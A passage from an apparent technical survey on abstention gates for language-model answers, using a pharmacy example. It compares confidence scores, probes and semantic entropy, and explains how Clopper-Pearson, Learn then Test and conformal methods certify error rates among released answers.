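- Suppose *R* determines *Y*. Then each score goes with a single correct decision. List the scores with their decisions, and the list is a gate that never makes a mistake.
- Suppose some gate *h* never makes a mistake. Then *Y* = *h*(*R*) for every input. Anyone who knows *R* can compute *h*(*R*), and so knows *Y*. That means *R* determines *Y*.

When *R* does not determine *Y*, the resulting error rate is easy to calculate. Suppose a share *p* of the inputs with a given score is safe. The gate can't distinguish these inputs from the rest, so it is wrong on a share 1 − *p* if it releases them all and on a share *p* if it withholds them all. For the 1,200 drug questions that score 0.9, releasing the answers puts 120 wrong ones on the screen, and withholding them causes 1,080 needless calls to the pharmacist.

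Prakash and colleagues also say that whenever a region of scores contains both safe and unsafe answers, any gate must make errors in it. This is true of regions where the gate makes the same decision throughout, such as everything above its threshold, but not of every region. If every safe answer scores above 0.5 and every unsafe one below, the region from 0 to 1 contains both kinds, but a threshold at 0.5 separates them perfectly.

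The theorem covers every score, including probes and outside checkers, and it nearly restates what it means for a gate to use only one number. It also applies to the pressure switch, since the same pressure can be safe in a sound reactor vessel and dangerous in a corroded one. Engineers accept pressure as a trigger because they have independent reasons to think it nearly determines the danger, and they inspect for corrosion. A safety officer doesn't need perfection either, and a 3% error rate may be good enough for her. But when right and wrong answers share a score, moving the threshold can't separate them, so she needs a different score or a second one. Even a good score's record carries over to new questions only if the relation between score and error stays the same.

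Extra information improves a confidence score only if it bears on correctness. Prakash and colleagues asked models about images, then blurred the image, replaced it with a blank or changed the question, and recorded how the answers and their confidence changed. On HallusionBench, a test of visual errors, these changes identified the type of failure with an AUROC of 0.769, against 0.634 for confidence alone. But folding them into the confidence score with three simple formulas could make its ranking of right and wrong answers worse.

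### Confidently wrong answers

A score that measures the spread of a model's answers cannot detect errors the model makes consistently. If a model has thoroughly learned a false fact, it will give the same wrong answer every time, and the entropy will be zero.

Phillips and colleagues looked for this in four small language models. They used 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA for general knowledge, BioASQ for biomedical research and MedicalQA for medical exams. Each model gave one answer for another language model to mark, and ten more for computing semantic entropy. The researchers fitted their probes on 70% of the questions, chose thresholds on 15% and tested on the last 15%. On TriviaQA the scores had these AUROCs:

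| Model | Right with no gate | Token probability | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Entropy and probe combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 0.664 | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 0.632 | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 0.504 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

No score is best for every model. Token probability is fairly informative for Ministral but no better than chance for Gemma, so a developer who chose it based on the Ministral result and then switched to Gemma would have a useless gate. Differences of 0.02 or 0.03 may be noise, since each test had only about 150 questions.

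Qwen's entropy was essentially zero on many TriviaQA questions, including some it answered correctly and some it answered incorrectly, so entropy could not separate the two groups. The correctness probe gave these questions a range of scores, often assigning higher risk to the wrong answers, which explains why it did better than entropy on this model.

A cluster of answers at zero entropy also sets a minimum error rate. Suppose 100 answers have zero entropy and 20 of them are wrong. The strictest entropy gate that still answers anything releases all 100, so 20% of the released answers are wrong, and no threshold can lower that rate. Phillips and colleagues found this kind of minimum with Ministral on BioASQ, where the model was right about half the time. Gates using token probability, semantic entropy or the entropy probe could not reduce the error rate among released answers to 15% without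 withholding nearly everything. Adding the correctness probe lowered the minimum.

They also set thresholds for target error rates from 5% to 30% and measured how far the actual error rate was from the target. For Ministral on BioASQ, the average gap was 18.7 percentage points with token probability and 7.1 with semantic entropy. Adding the correctness probe reduced the gaps to 7.0 and 6.1.

Phillips and colleagues' full results show that the probe's effect on AUROC depends on the score it is combined with, although they describe the improvement as consistent across the three question sets. Averaged over the four models, adding the probe to token probability raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.81 on TriviaQA, from 0.66 to 0.73 on BioASQ and from 0.62 to 0.66 on MedicalQA. Adding it to semantic entropy raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.84 on TriviaQA, but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.74 on BioASQ and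 from 0.70 to 0.69 on MedicalQA. Combining the probe with token probability is attractive in practice because it comes close to semantic entropy on TriviaQA without needing ten extra answers per question.

MedicalQA is the closest of the three to the pharmacy's questions, and all the scores did worse there. The models answered only 17% to 23% of its questions correctly, which left few right answers for a probe to learn from. For Ministral, adding the probe to semantic entropy cut the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628.

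These models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and they gave short answers that a marker could compare with a reference. Larger models may fail in other ways, and the results don't show how the scores would behave on a page of advice. The probe also needs labelled examples. Phillips and colleagues fitted the combined score on the same examples as the probe, so the combined score relies slightly too much on the probe.

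### Questions with a false premise

A pharmacist might ask how many hours apart a patient should take two drugs that are unsafe to combine at any interval. The model can answer fluently and with high confidence, but any number of hours would be wrong. The gate needs to check the question's assumption that a safe interval exists, as well as the answer.

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether one score can detect both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered a sample of questions from SelfAware, about half of which have a definite answer. This gave three groups: right answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and answers to unanswerable questions. For each model, Wagner trained small classifiers of the same type on two sources: answer confidence (based on token probabilities) and the model's internal activity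 on the question.

Answer confidence predicted whether an attempted answer was right with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84. It predicted whether the question had an answer with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, while internal activity predicted this with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. In the smallest model, wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions had nearly the same average confidence.

A gate should withhold both, so that overlap is not a fault in itself. The harm is that the gate must also withhold some right answers. Wagner required a gate for Llama 3.1 8B to release at most 15% of its answers to unanswerable questions and at most half of its wrong answers to answerable ones. A gate on answer confidence alone released 5 of the 16 right answers in the test. With separate thresholds for answer confidence and answerability, it released 12. A learned formula that combined the two into one number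 released 13, so the weakness lies in the particular score rather than in using a single number. Sixteen answers is a very small sample, and a gate that releases half of the wrong answers would not be useful to a pharmacy.

The figure of 0.99 is also weaker evidence than it looks. SelfAware's unanswerable questions are often philosophical, and a simple classifier that used only the words of each question, without a language model, reached 0.87. A probe could therefore score well by picking up on vocabulary.

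Wagner ran two kinds of matched test to remove this advantage. The first used CREPE, a set of real questions from one Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false assumption. On 500 ordinary questions and 500 with false premises, the word classifier scored only 0.59. Classifiers trained on answer confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so the models were about as confident on false premises as on sound ones. Probes of the same type trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.69 to 0.73, and a simpler method comparing average activity on the two kinds of question scored 0.74 to 0.78. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound scored 0.67 at best.

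In the second kind of test, the questions kept the same form and only the entity changed, such as the country in a question about capitals. For Gemma 2 2B, internal activity identified the cases labelled unknown with an AUROC of 0.98 for capitals, 0.93 for official languages and 1.00 for currencies, while output confidence scored 0.55, 0.42 and 0.55. For Qwen2.5-3B, internal activity scored 0.80 on capitals and 0.87 on languages, and output confidence was again near chance. These sets are small, with 28 to 59 groups of questions each, but vocabulary can't explain the difference. Output confidence did well on questions about invented countries, with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was lower for unfamiliar names.

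When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions, the model objected to 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound questions. When a probe chose which questions got that instruction, the model objected to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. For the pharmacy, these results support scoring the question and the answer separately, with a different fallback for each.

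### Familiar questions

On many ordinary question sets, confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones much better than chance, and often well enough to be useful. The pharmacy's example gate releases nine-tenths of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones. A two-level score that split the answers this way would have an AUROC of 0.825. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy roughly matched or beat that figure for three of the four models that Phillips and colleagues tested. In *Unsure but Certain*, agreement between ten samples had an AUROC of 0.842 on the same noisy arithmetic where the model's ordinary confidence had scored 0.575.

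The accuracy of stated confidence varies with the model. On TriviaQA, Yang and colleagues found an average squared error of 0.120 for gpt-oss-20b, against 0.264 for random numbers. For Qwen3-8B, the error was 0.246, only a little better than the 0.287 that random numbers would have given on its questions.

Probes may also work better on larger models. When Wagner used internal activity to predict whether an answer would be right, the AUROC was about 0.6 in the two smallest models and 0.80 to 0.88 in the three largest. The models come from different families and the samples are small, so size may not fully explain the difference.

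Confidence also ranks answers better when the questions are easy. Rabanser and Papernot divided a general exam by difficulty and measured how far Gemma 3 4B's confidence fell short of an ideal ranking, averaged over all answer rates. The shortfall was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the hardest. Some of that difference is automatic, because a model that gets nearly everything right has few errors to rank wrongly.

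In most of these tests, the researchers developed and tested the score on questions from the same collection. The safety officer can match those conditions by drawing a calibration set from her own pharmacy's questions. She can compare several scores on it, measuring common and rare drugs separately so that a good average doesn't hide poor performance on either group.

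## Certifying a threshold with labelled examples

On the pharmacy's 1,000 calibration questions, 3.0% of the model's answers were wrong. Another thousand questions from the same pharmacy might give 2% or 4%. The safety officer needs an upper limit on the error rate that accounts for this chance variation and stays valid when she uses the same questions to pick the threshold. Standard statistical methods can provide such a limit for any score, however the model produces it.

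### From a count to an upper limit

Take one threshold, fixed in advance. Suppose *m* calibration answers reach it and *e* of them are wrong. If the gate's true error among answers is *b*, the number of wrong ones behaves like the number of heads in *m* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *b*. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit, which dates from 1934, is the value of *b* at which a count of *e* or fewer has probability exactly δ. It solves

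Σ C(*m*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ,

where the sum runs from *j* = 0 to *e*, and C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* answers from *m*.

For 25 errors in 835 answers and δ = 0.10, the upper limit on the true error rate is 3.9%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one sample in ten would contain 25 or fewer errors. The officer's observed 3.0% therefore supports a claim that the true rate is at most 4%, but not that it is at most 3%. Geifman and El-Yaniv use this limit because it is the tightest available for a single test. Simpler formulas approximate it and give higher limits.

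### Choosing among several thresholds

To certify 3%, the officer has to try stricter thresholds, and every extra one gives a lucky sample another chance to mislead her. The usual procedure guards against this:

1. Freeze the model, the prompt and the score.
2. Fix a list of *G* candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
3. For each candidate, count the released answers and the wrong ones among them.
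4. Compute the Clopper-Pearson limit with δ/*G* in place of δ.
5. Keep the most permissive threshold whose limit is at most the target α. If none passes, issue no threshold and withhold everything.

Dividing δ by *G* is the Bonferroni correction. If each bad threshold has at most a δ/*G* chance of passing, the chance that any of them passes is at most δ.

Suppose the officer fixes five candidates, with α = 3% and δ = 0.10:

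| Threshold | Released | Wrong | Observed error | Limit at δ/5 | Limit at δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.85 | 740 | 15 | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| 0.80 | 835 | 25 | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 40 | 4.4% | 6.1% | 5.5% |

With the correction, only the 0.90 threshold passes, and the gate releases 600 answers. The 0.95 threshold has the lowest observed error but fails, because 200 answers are too few to rule out a true rate above 3%.

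Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to cut the list to about log₂ *m* thresholds, or ten for 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, they used about 5,000 images for calibration and a very strict δ of 0.001. With a target error rate of 1%, the gate released answers for 78.6% of the test images, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a general framework. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error is above α, and it certifies the threshold if the data reject that hypothesis. Any testing method works if it limits the chance of even one false rejection to δ, and some are less conservative than the Bonferroni correction.

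One of these is fixed-sequence testing. The officer chooses an order in advance, say from strictest to most permissive, tests each threshold at the full δ and stops at the first failure. This needs no correction because she can't certify any bad threshold without first passing the earliest bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. In the table's last column, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 pass and 0.80 fails, so the gate can release 740 answers instead of 600.

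The drawback is that an early failure ends the testing. One more error at 0.95 would have raised its limit to 3.3%, and the officer would have certified nothing. *I-CALM* reduces this risk by starting the sequence at several points and dividing δ among them. The officer also has to choose her method before she sees the labels, since running both and keeping the better result would give her a second chance to certify a threshold by luck.

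### What the certificate guarantees

The procedure supports the following statement:

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the procedure either returns no threshold or returns one at which the true error rate among the answers given is at most α.

The probability refers to the sampling of calibration questions. If many officers each drew their own set from the same stream and ran the procedure, on average at most a share δ of them would get a threshold whose true error exceeds α. The guarantee does not give the probability that any particular answer is right.

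It is also easy to confuse the error rate among submitted answers with the share of all questions answered wrongly. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) calibrated a gate so that a model would, on average, submit wrong answers to at most 6.5% of a set of competition mathematics problems. In testing, it submitted wrong answers to 5.8%, but it answered few of the problems, and about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

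The certificate holds regardless of how good the model's confidence score is, because Geifman and El-Yaniv assume nothing about the score. The score only determines which answers are released, and labels from outside the model show whether those answers are right. Each released calibration answer is a random draw from the answers the gate would release in use, so counting the wrong ones measures the gate's error directly. With a poor score, the gate releases few answers or none.

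With the gate wired to a random number generator, about 10% of the released answers would be wrong. If that gate released as many answers at each threshold as the table shows, its chance of passing at any of the five thresholds with the Bonferroni correction would be less than one in a million.

This is the best reply to the worry that nobody can verify a gate based on a model's own confidence. The officer can treat the score as an arbitrary number from an untrusted source and still get a valid limit on the gate's error. But the limit applies only to the population she sampled, and only if she drew the questions independently and labelled the answers correctly.

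It is also an average over that population, so the error rate on rare drugs can still be high. To rule that out, she needs a separate certificate for each group, and enough labelled examples in each.

Comparing several scores on the same calibration set also weakens the guarantee. Chen and Li note that certifying several configurations separately does not give a joint guarantee. If the officer tries four scores with five thresholds each and keeps the best result, she has tested 20 candidates and should divide δ by 20. Or she can first choose the score using separate labelled questions.

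### How many examples it takes

Even an excellent gate can fail to get a certificate if there are too few examples. When none of the *m* released answers is wrong, the Clopper-Pearson equation reduces to (1 − *b*)ᵐ = δ/*G*. The limit is then at most α when

*m* ≥ log(*G*/δ) / −log(1 − α).

With α = δ = 0.10, that takes 22 error-free answers for a single threshold and 51 for 20 candidates. The pharmacy's 3% target requires 76 and 174. These counts include only released answers, so if the gate releases 60% of questions, the officer needs about 290 labelled questions to get 174 released answers.

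A real gate makes some errors, so certifying it takes more released answers than certifying an error-free gate. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, calculates that with a 10% target and 20 candidates, a gate whose observed error is half the target needs about 195 released answers.

Chen and Li encountered this limit on hard problems. They tried to certify the error among answers for 72 combinations of model, token budget and target on each of two sets of mathematics problems, using ten candidates per test. They obtained 49 certificates on DAPO, in an analysis done after the main study. On the harder Omni-MATH, they obtained three, all for a target of 30%.

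### The least a gate must withhold

More labels do not remove every obstacle. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a minimum that applies to any gate, even one with a perfect score. Let μ be the base error rate, and let *M* be the largest loss that one answer can cause, which is 1 when answers are simply right or wrong. If the gate releases a share *p* of its answers, the released ones contribute at most α*p* to the total loss, and the withheld ones at most *M*(1 − *p*). Hence

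μ ≤ α*p* + *M*(1 − *p*),

and rearranging gives

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (*M* − α).

The pharmacy's model has a base error rate of 10%, and the target is 3%. The gate must therefore withhold at least 0.07/0.97, or about 7.2%, of the answers. With a perfect confidence score, the gate would reach this minimum by withholding about 72 of the 1,000 answers, all of them wrong.

The officer's gate has to withhold 165 answers to bring the observed error down to 3%. That is 93 more than the minimum, because the score ranks answers imperfectly. Certifying the 3% with 1,000 labelled questions raises the total to 260 with fixed-sequence testing or 400 with the Bonferroni correction. More labels would reduce the number added by certification, but only a better score would reduce the 93.

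Kotte's own examples have much higher base error rates. A 72-billion-parameter model picking out names of people and places in news text had a base loss of 24%, so meeting a 10% target requires withholding at least 15.6% of its outputs. For a 3-billion-parameter model with a base loss of 42%, the minimum is 35.6%. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, and the most successful of three statistical limits certified only 80 of them at strict targets. Estimating μ first takes little work and shows whether a target is realistic.

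### When few draws produce a certificate

Geifman and El-Yaniv had about 5,000 labelled images, and Angelopoulos and colleagues used about the same number for a similar test on ImageNet. A pharmacy that pays an expert to grade every answer may have only a hundred labelled examples. Balaji studied how useful certificates are with so few labels, using seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and about 37,000 graded solutions.

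The certification tests used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A program can mark these automatically, but Balaji deliberately used only 67 to 158 calibration problems per model, to imitate a task that needs expert grading. The models wrote out their reasoning, and small classifiers turned five kinds of signal into scores:

- statistics of the token probabilities
- two readings that translate the model's internal activity into words and track how they change from step to step
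- the geometry of the written steps, after another model had turned them into lists of numbers
- a probe on the model's internal activity

The main comparison covered three of these signals on all seven models, for 21 combinations. Balaji set the target error rate at three-quarters of each model's base error rate and repeated the random split of the problems 1,000 times. For 15 of the 21 combinations, the standard procedure returned a threshold in at most 10% of the splits. With a 5% target, it almost never returned one.

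The most accurate models were hard to certify. Qwen3-8B was wrong on about 9% of problems, and its calibration set of 74 problems contained about seven errors. To certify even a 9% error rate, the score had to place at least 58 answers above the threshold with no errors among them.

The probe released more answers than the interpretable signals did, about two to three times as many on average when the target equalled the base error rate. Across the models, the answer rate at this target was more closely related to the score's AUROC than to the model's accuracy, though seven models are too few to establish a pattern.

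If the procedure rarely issues a certificate, those it does issue can also be wrong at a rate above δ. Let *P* be the probability that the procedure issues a threshold. It can fail only when it issues one, and it fails in at most δ of all draws. The chance that an issued certificate is wrong can therefore be as high as δ/*P*, up to a maximum of 1.

With δ = 0.10 and *P* = 0.5, up to 20% of issued certificates can be wrong. If *P* is 0.10 or less, all of them can be. For example, a procedure could satisfy the formal guarantee with δ = 0.10 by ignoring the data, releasing every answer in one draw out of ten, and releasing nothing otherwise.

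The usual wording makes this easy to miss. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold its algorithm returns meets the target. That probability covers all draws, including those for which the algorithm returns no threshold, so setting δ = 0.1 does not guarantee that 90% of returned thresholds meet the target.

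To see how often issued certificates are wrong, Balaji simulated scores from bell curves, so that the true error at every threshold was known, and ran 20,000 calibration draws per setting with δ = 0.10. These are three of the settings:

| Base error | AUROC | Calibration examples | Target | Draws that issue a threshold | Issued thresholds that miss the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% | 0.3% |
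| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 52% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 69% |

At most 0.3% of all draws failed in any setting, far below the permitted 10%, so the procedure was valid throughout. Yet more than two-thirds of the certificates it issued in the last row were wrong. In another setting, it issued two certificates in 20,000 draws, and both were wrong.

Most wrong certificates exceeded their target only slightly, typically by 4% to 12% of its value, so the actual rate for a target of 11% might be a little over 12%. The two thresholds in the rarest setting exceeded their targets by 54% and 63%.

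The officer can't learn *P* from a single run. Balaji recommends reporting it with the answer rate, and shows that a simulation based on the training data can roughly predict it before anyone labels the calibration set. The forecasts were off by ten percentage points on average, but they ranked the 21 combinations fairly well. The officer can also choose a smaller δ. With δ = 0.01 and *P* of at least one half, an issued certificate is wrong at most 2% of the time. For a 10% target and a single threshold, this raises the minimum number of error-free answers from 22 to 44.

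Balaji also improved the procedure by taking its thresholds from the training data and using fixed-sequence testing, which avoids the Bonferroni correction. The new version skips thresholds too strict to release the minimum number of calibration answers needed for a certificate, and it uses a simulation to set how far above that minimum to start. None of these choices uses the calibration labels, so the guarantee holds.

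With the target set at three-quarters of the base error rate, the improved version issued a threshold in 28% of draws on average, compared with 10% for the standard procedure, and its average answer rate was 16% rather than 5%. It released more answers in all 21 combinations. More labels also help if the score is good enough. In simulations with a 16% base error rate and a 12% target, a score with an AUROC of 0.76 was usually enough to certify a threshold once there were about 200 labelled problems, and to release half of the answers once there were about 500. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems were not enough to release half.

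### Eight matching answers

Medical question answering is close to the pharmacy's task. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) examines a system that samples eight answers from a language model. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts and tries again, for up to eight rounds. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 questions (59%). All eight were wrong on 100 of those questions (13.4%).

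Agreement can't separate the 100 wrong answers from the 646 right ones, because it is the same for all of them. Wang and colleagues therefore built a score from two other signals. The first was how well the conclusions of the eight explanations supported one another. For the second, they had the system search for documents that might contradict the shared answer, then asked the model again with those documents in view. When asked again, the majority abandoned 14.0% of the wrong answers and 4.2% of the right ones. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.685.

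They then applied Learn then Test with 20 thresholds and δ = 0.05, treating unanimous questions and questions where the answers at first differed as separate groups. For a 15% error target, the gate released 55.3% of the unanimous answers on average, and 9.0% of those were wrong. In 50 random splits into calibration and test halves, the test error never exceeded the target, though all the splits reused the same questions.

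The 15% certificate adds little protection, because the system's error on these questions was already 13.4% with no gate. The observed 9.0% is an improvement, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. After increasing the calibration set to 875 unanimous questions, Wang and colleagues could certify a more useful target of 10%. At that target, the gate released 21.9% of the answers, and 6.5% of those were wrong. At the 15% target, the larger set raised the answer rate to 89.2%.

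The 10% result also contradicts a remark in the paper's discussion that a group with a base error rate above the target gets no certified region. By Kotte's formula, lowering the error rate from 13.4% to 10% requires withholding at least 3.8% of the answers, which is possible if the score is informative and there are enough labels.

Certification depended on grouping the questions. When Wang and colleagues calibrated on all MedQA questions together, Learn then Test certified nothing at any target from 5% to 20%. It also certified nothing when they pooled the unanimous questions from MedQA with those from another medical exam, where 17.7% of unanimous answers were wrong. Adding another hospital's questions to enlarge the pharmacy's sample could therefore make certification harder, and the result would describe the combined questions instead of her pharmacy's own.

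### Outside the sampled population

Balaji also tested the thresholds from the school mathematics problems on science exams, common-sense questions and logic puzzles, which the certificates were not meant to cover. The target was each model's base error rate on the mathematics problems. This gave 72 combinations of model, task and signal. In 45 of them, the model's base error rate on the new task was above the target, and the error rate among answered questions exceeded the target in 40 of those 45. In the other 27, the new task was easier, and the error rate among answered questions never exceeded the target.

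On the new tasks, using the gates was only slightly safer than releasing every answer. The median error among released answers was 94% of the new task's base error rate. The certificates met their targets on easier tasks mainly because those tasks were easier. For Qwen2.5-7B, the target was 22% and the base error rate on the logic puzzles was 41%. The gate using token probabilities released a third of the answers, and 42% of those were wrong.

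Changing how the system picks its answers can have a similar effect. Many systems sample several answers and show the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*n*. This favours answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Balaji set thresholds on ordinary single answers and then applied them to the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers.

For the probe on Qwen3-4B, the error among released answers rose from 0.87 times the target with one answer to 1.52 times with 32, or about 15% against a target of 10%. For token probabilities, it rose from 0.78 to 1.12 times the target on the same model and from 0.92 to 1.25 times on Qwen3.5-4B. The exception was the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, whose error was 0.70 times the target with one answer, 0.89 with eight and 0.69 with 32.

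Yet the test error exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of all draws, because most draws produced no threshold. Someone who compared only that figure with δ = 0.10 would have missed the problem.

The certificate becomes valid again if the calibration answers go through the same selection, so a pharmacy that shows the best of 32 answers should calibrate on the best of 32. With this change, the average answer rate fell to 0.5% or less in three of Balaji's four main cases. In the fourth, the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, it rose from 9% to 22%, because picking the best answer had lowered the model's own error rate to 12%, below the 16% target.

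## What conformal guarantees say about released answers

A vendor might instead promise the safety officer "90% coverage, whatever the model". Promises like this come from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk and others have developed since the late 1990s. The methods make no assumptions about the model and work with any number of calibration examples. But "coverage" means that a set of candidate answers contains the correct one, while an abstention gate releases a single answer, so the officer still has to work out what the promise implies for the answers her staff will read.

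### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, is easiest to follow with a fixed list of possible answers. Suppose the pharmacy's model grades each pair of drugs as "no interaction", "monitor", "adjust the dose" or "avoid", and gives each grade a probability. The officer has *n* = 1,000 calibration questions and will accept a failure rate ε of 10%. The procedure, which Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives in a more general form, then has four steps:

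1. For each calibration question, record the probability that the model gave to the correct grade.
2. Sort these 1,000 numbers from lowest to highest.
3. Take the number in position ε(*n* + 1), rounded down. Here that is the 100th lowest. Suppose it is 0.15.
4. For a new question, keep every grade with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives the four grades of a new question probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains two grades. If it gives them 0.93, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, the set contains one. The guarantee is

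P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − ε.

Exchangeability is enough to prove this. If we sort the new question and the 1,000 calibration questions by the probability of their correct grade, the new one is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 positions, because the questions are exchangeable. Its set leaves out the correct grade only if it lands among the lowest 100. The chance of that is 100/1,001, or just under 10%, and ties can only reduce it.

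The argument does not depend on the model's accuracy. A poor model gives low probabilities to many correct grades, which lowers the cutoff and makes the sets larger, but the sets still contain the correct grade at the promised rate.

The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the officer might have drawn. Vovk also bounds the failure rate for a single calibration set, using the same binomial arithmetic as a threshold certificate. If the questions are independent draws, at least 90% of calibration sets of 1,000 questions give a failure rate of at most about 11.2%.

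### From a set to a gate

A simple gate releases an answer when the set holds exactly one candidate and calls the pharmacist otherwise. Three statements about this gate are easy to confuse:

- The set contains the correct answer. This is set coverage, and it is what the vendor promises.
- The gate releases an answer and the answer is wrong. This is a share of all questions, including those the gate withholds.
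- A released answer is wrong. This is the error among answers, a share of the released answers only.

Take 1,000 new questions with 90% set coverage, so that 100 sets lack the correct answer. Suppose 400 of the sets hold a single candidate. How many wrong answers the staff see depends on where the 100 failures fall:

| | All 100 failures in one-candidate sets | 10 failures in one-candidate sets |
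|---|---|---|
| Sets without the correct answer | 10% of questions | 10% of questions |
| Released and wrong | 10% of questions | 1% of questions |
| Error among answers | 100/400 = 25% | 10/400 = 2.5% |

The vendor's guarantee holds in both columns. In the first, a quarter of the answers on the screen are wrong.

The first column is the normal case for yes-or-no questions. A set that holds both "yes" and "no" always contains the correct answer. So unless some sets are empty, every set that misses the correct answer has one candidate, and the gate releases that candidate. With more possible answers, some larger sets can also miss the correct answer, but a one-candidate set excludes more answers and so has more chances to exclude the correct one.

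The error among answers can be as high as ε divided by the answer rate. To guarantee at most 3% error this way while answering 40% of questions, the officer would need ε = 1.2%. But lowering ε also lowers the cutoff, which makes the sets larger and usually leaves fewer with a single candidate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* argues that a system that returns one answer or none needs a limit on the error among answers instead of set coverage.

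### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control works with any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the rule becomes more cautious. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that, for exchangeable data, the method keeps the expected loss on a new example at or below the chosen target α. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the set lacks the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

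A gate fits this framework if the loss is 1 when the gate releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can turn a 1 into a 0 by withholding a wrong answer, but never a 0 into a 1. If *W* is the number of wrong calibration answers that a threshold releases, the officer picks the lowest threshold with

(*W* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

Adding 1 to the numerator counts the new question as a released wrong answer, which is the worst case. In the earlier table of five thresholds, 0.80 released 25 wrong answers and 0.70 released 40. With α = 3%, 0.80 passes at 26/1,001 = 2.6% and 0.70 fails at 41/1,001 = 4.1%. The officer does not have to correct for the number of thresholds she tries. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains this in terms of stability. When the loss can only fall as the threshold rises, the threshold chosen without the new question is always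 at least as strict as one that would have been acceptable with it.

The gate can therefore release 835 answers, compared with 740 for the best certificate in the previous section, but its guarantee is weaker. It limits wrong answers to 3% of all questions, and only on average over calibration sets. When the gate answers most questions, 3% of all questions is close to 3% of answers. If it answered only a tenth of them, up to 30% of its answers could be wrong. Chen and Li's mathematics gate met its cap even though about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

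Conformal risk control can't directly bound the error rate among released answers, because that rate doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. Suppose a gate releases ten answers and two are wrong, so the error rate is 20%. A slightly higher threshold withholds one right answer, and the rate rises to 2/9, or 22%. The next increase withholds a wrong answer, and the rate drops to 1/8, or 12.5%.

The failure can be severe in theory. The original paper, *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), proves that when a loss can both rise and fall as the threshold gets stricter, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. The paper suggests replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. This new loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter, so the guarantee holds again.

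For the error among answers, however, this repair makes the gate useless. The error rate can be written as a loss that is 1 for a released wrong answer, 0 for a released right answer and α for a withheld answer. The average loss is at most α exactly when the error among answers is at most α. For each released right answer, some stricter threshold would withhold it, so the repaired loss raises its score from 0 to α. No question then scores below α, so the average can't either, and the extra allowance for the new question pushes it above α at every threshold, so none ever passes.

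### Methods aimed at the error among answers

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) introduced conformal selection, which avoids the difficulty by handling questions in batches. Each new answer's p-value is the number of wrong calibration answers that scored at least as high, plus 1, divided by *n* + 1. A small p-value means that wrong answers rarely score so well. In a batch of *m* answers, the method finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most α*k*/*m*, then releases the *k* answers with the smallest p-values. If the calibration and new questions are exchangeable, the expected share of wrong answers among those released is at most α, counting a batch with no releases as zero.

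Suppose the pharmacy answers 100 questions overnight, and 74 of the answers score at least 0.85. In the calibration set, 15 wrong answers scored that high, so each of the 74 has a p-value of at most 16/1,001, or 1.6%. This is below the limit for *k* = 74, which is 3% × 74/100 = 2.2%, so the method releases at least those 74.

In a batch of one question, the method releases the answer if its p-value is at most α, and the expected share of wrong answers becomes the probability that the answer is both released and wrong. A pharmacist who asks one question at a time therefore gets only the weaker guarantee of conformal risk control.

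*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) splits the work into two stages. A first threshold decides which inputs to accept, and a second sets the size of a candidate set for each accepted input. This selection can break exchangeability. If the first threshold depends only on the calibration data, the new input has a different role from the calibration examples, and the accepted ones may no longer be interchangeable with it.

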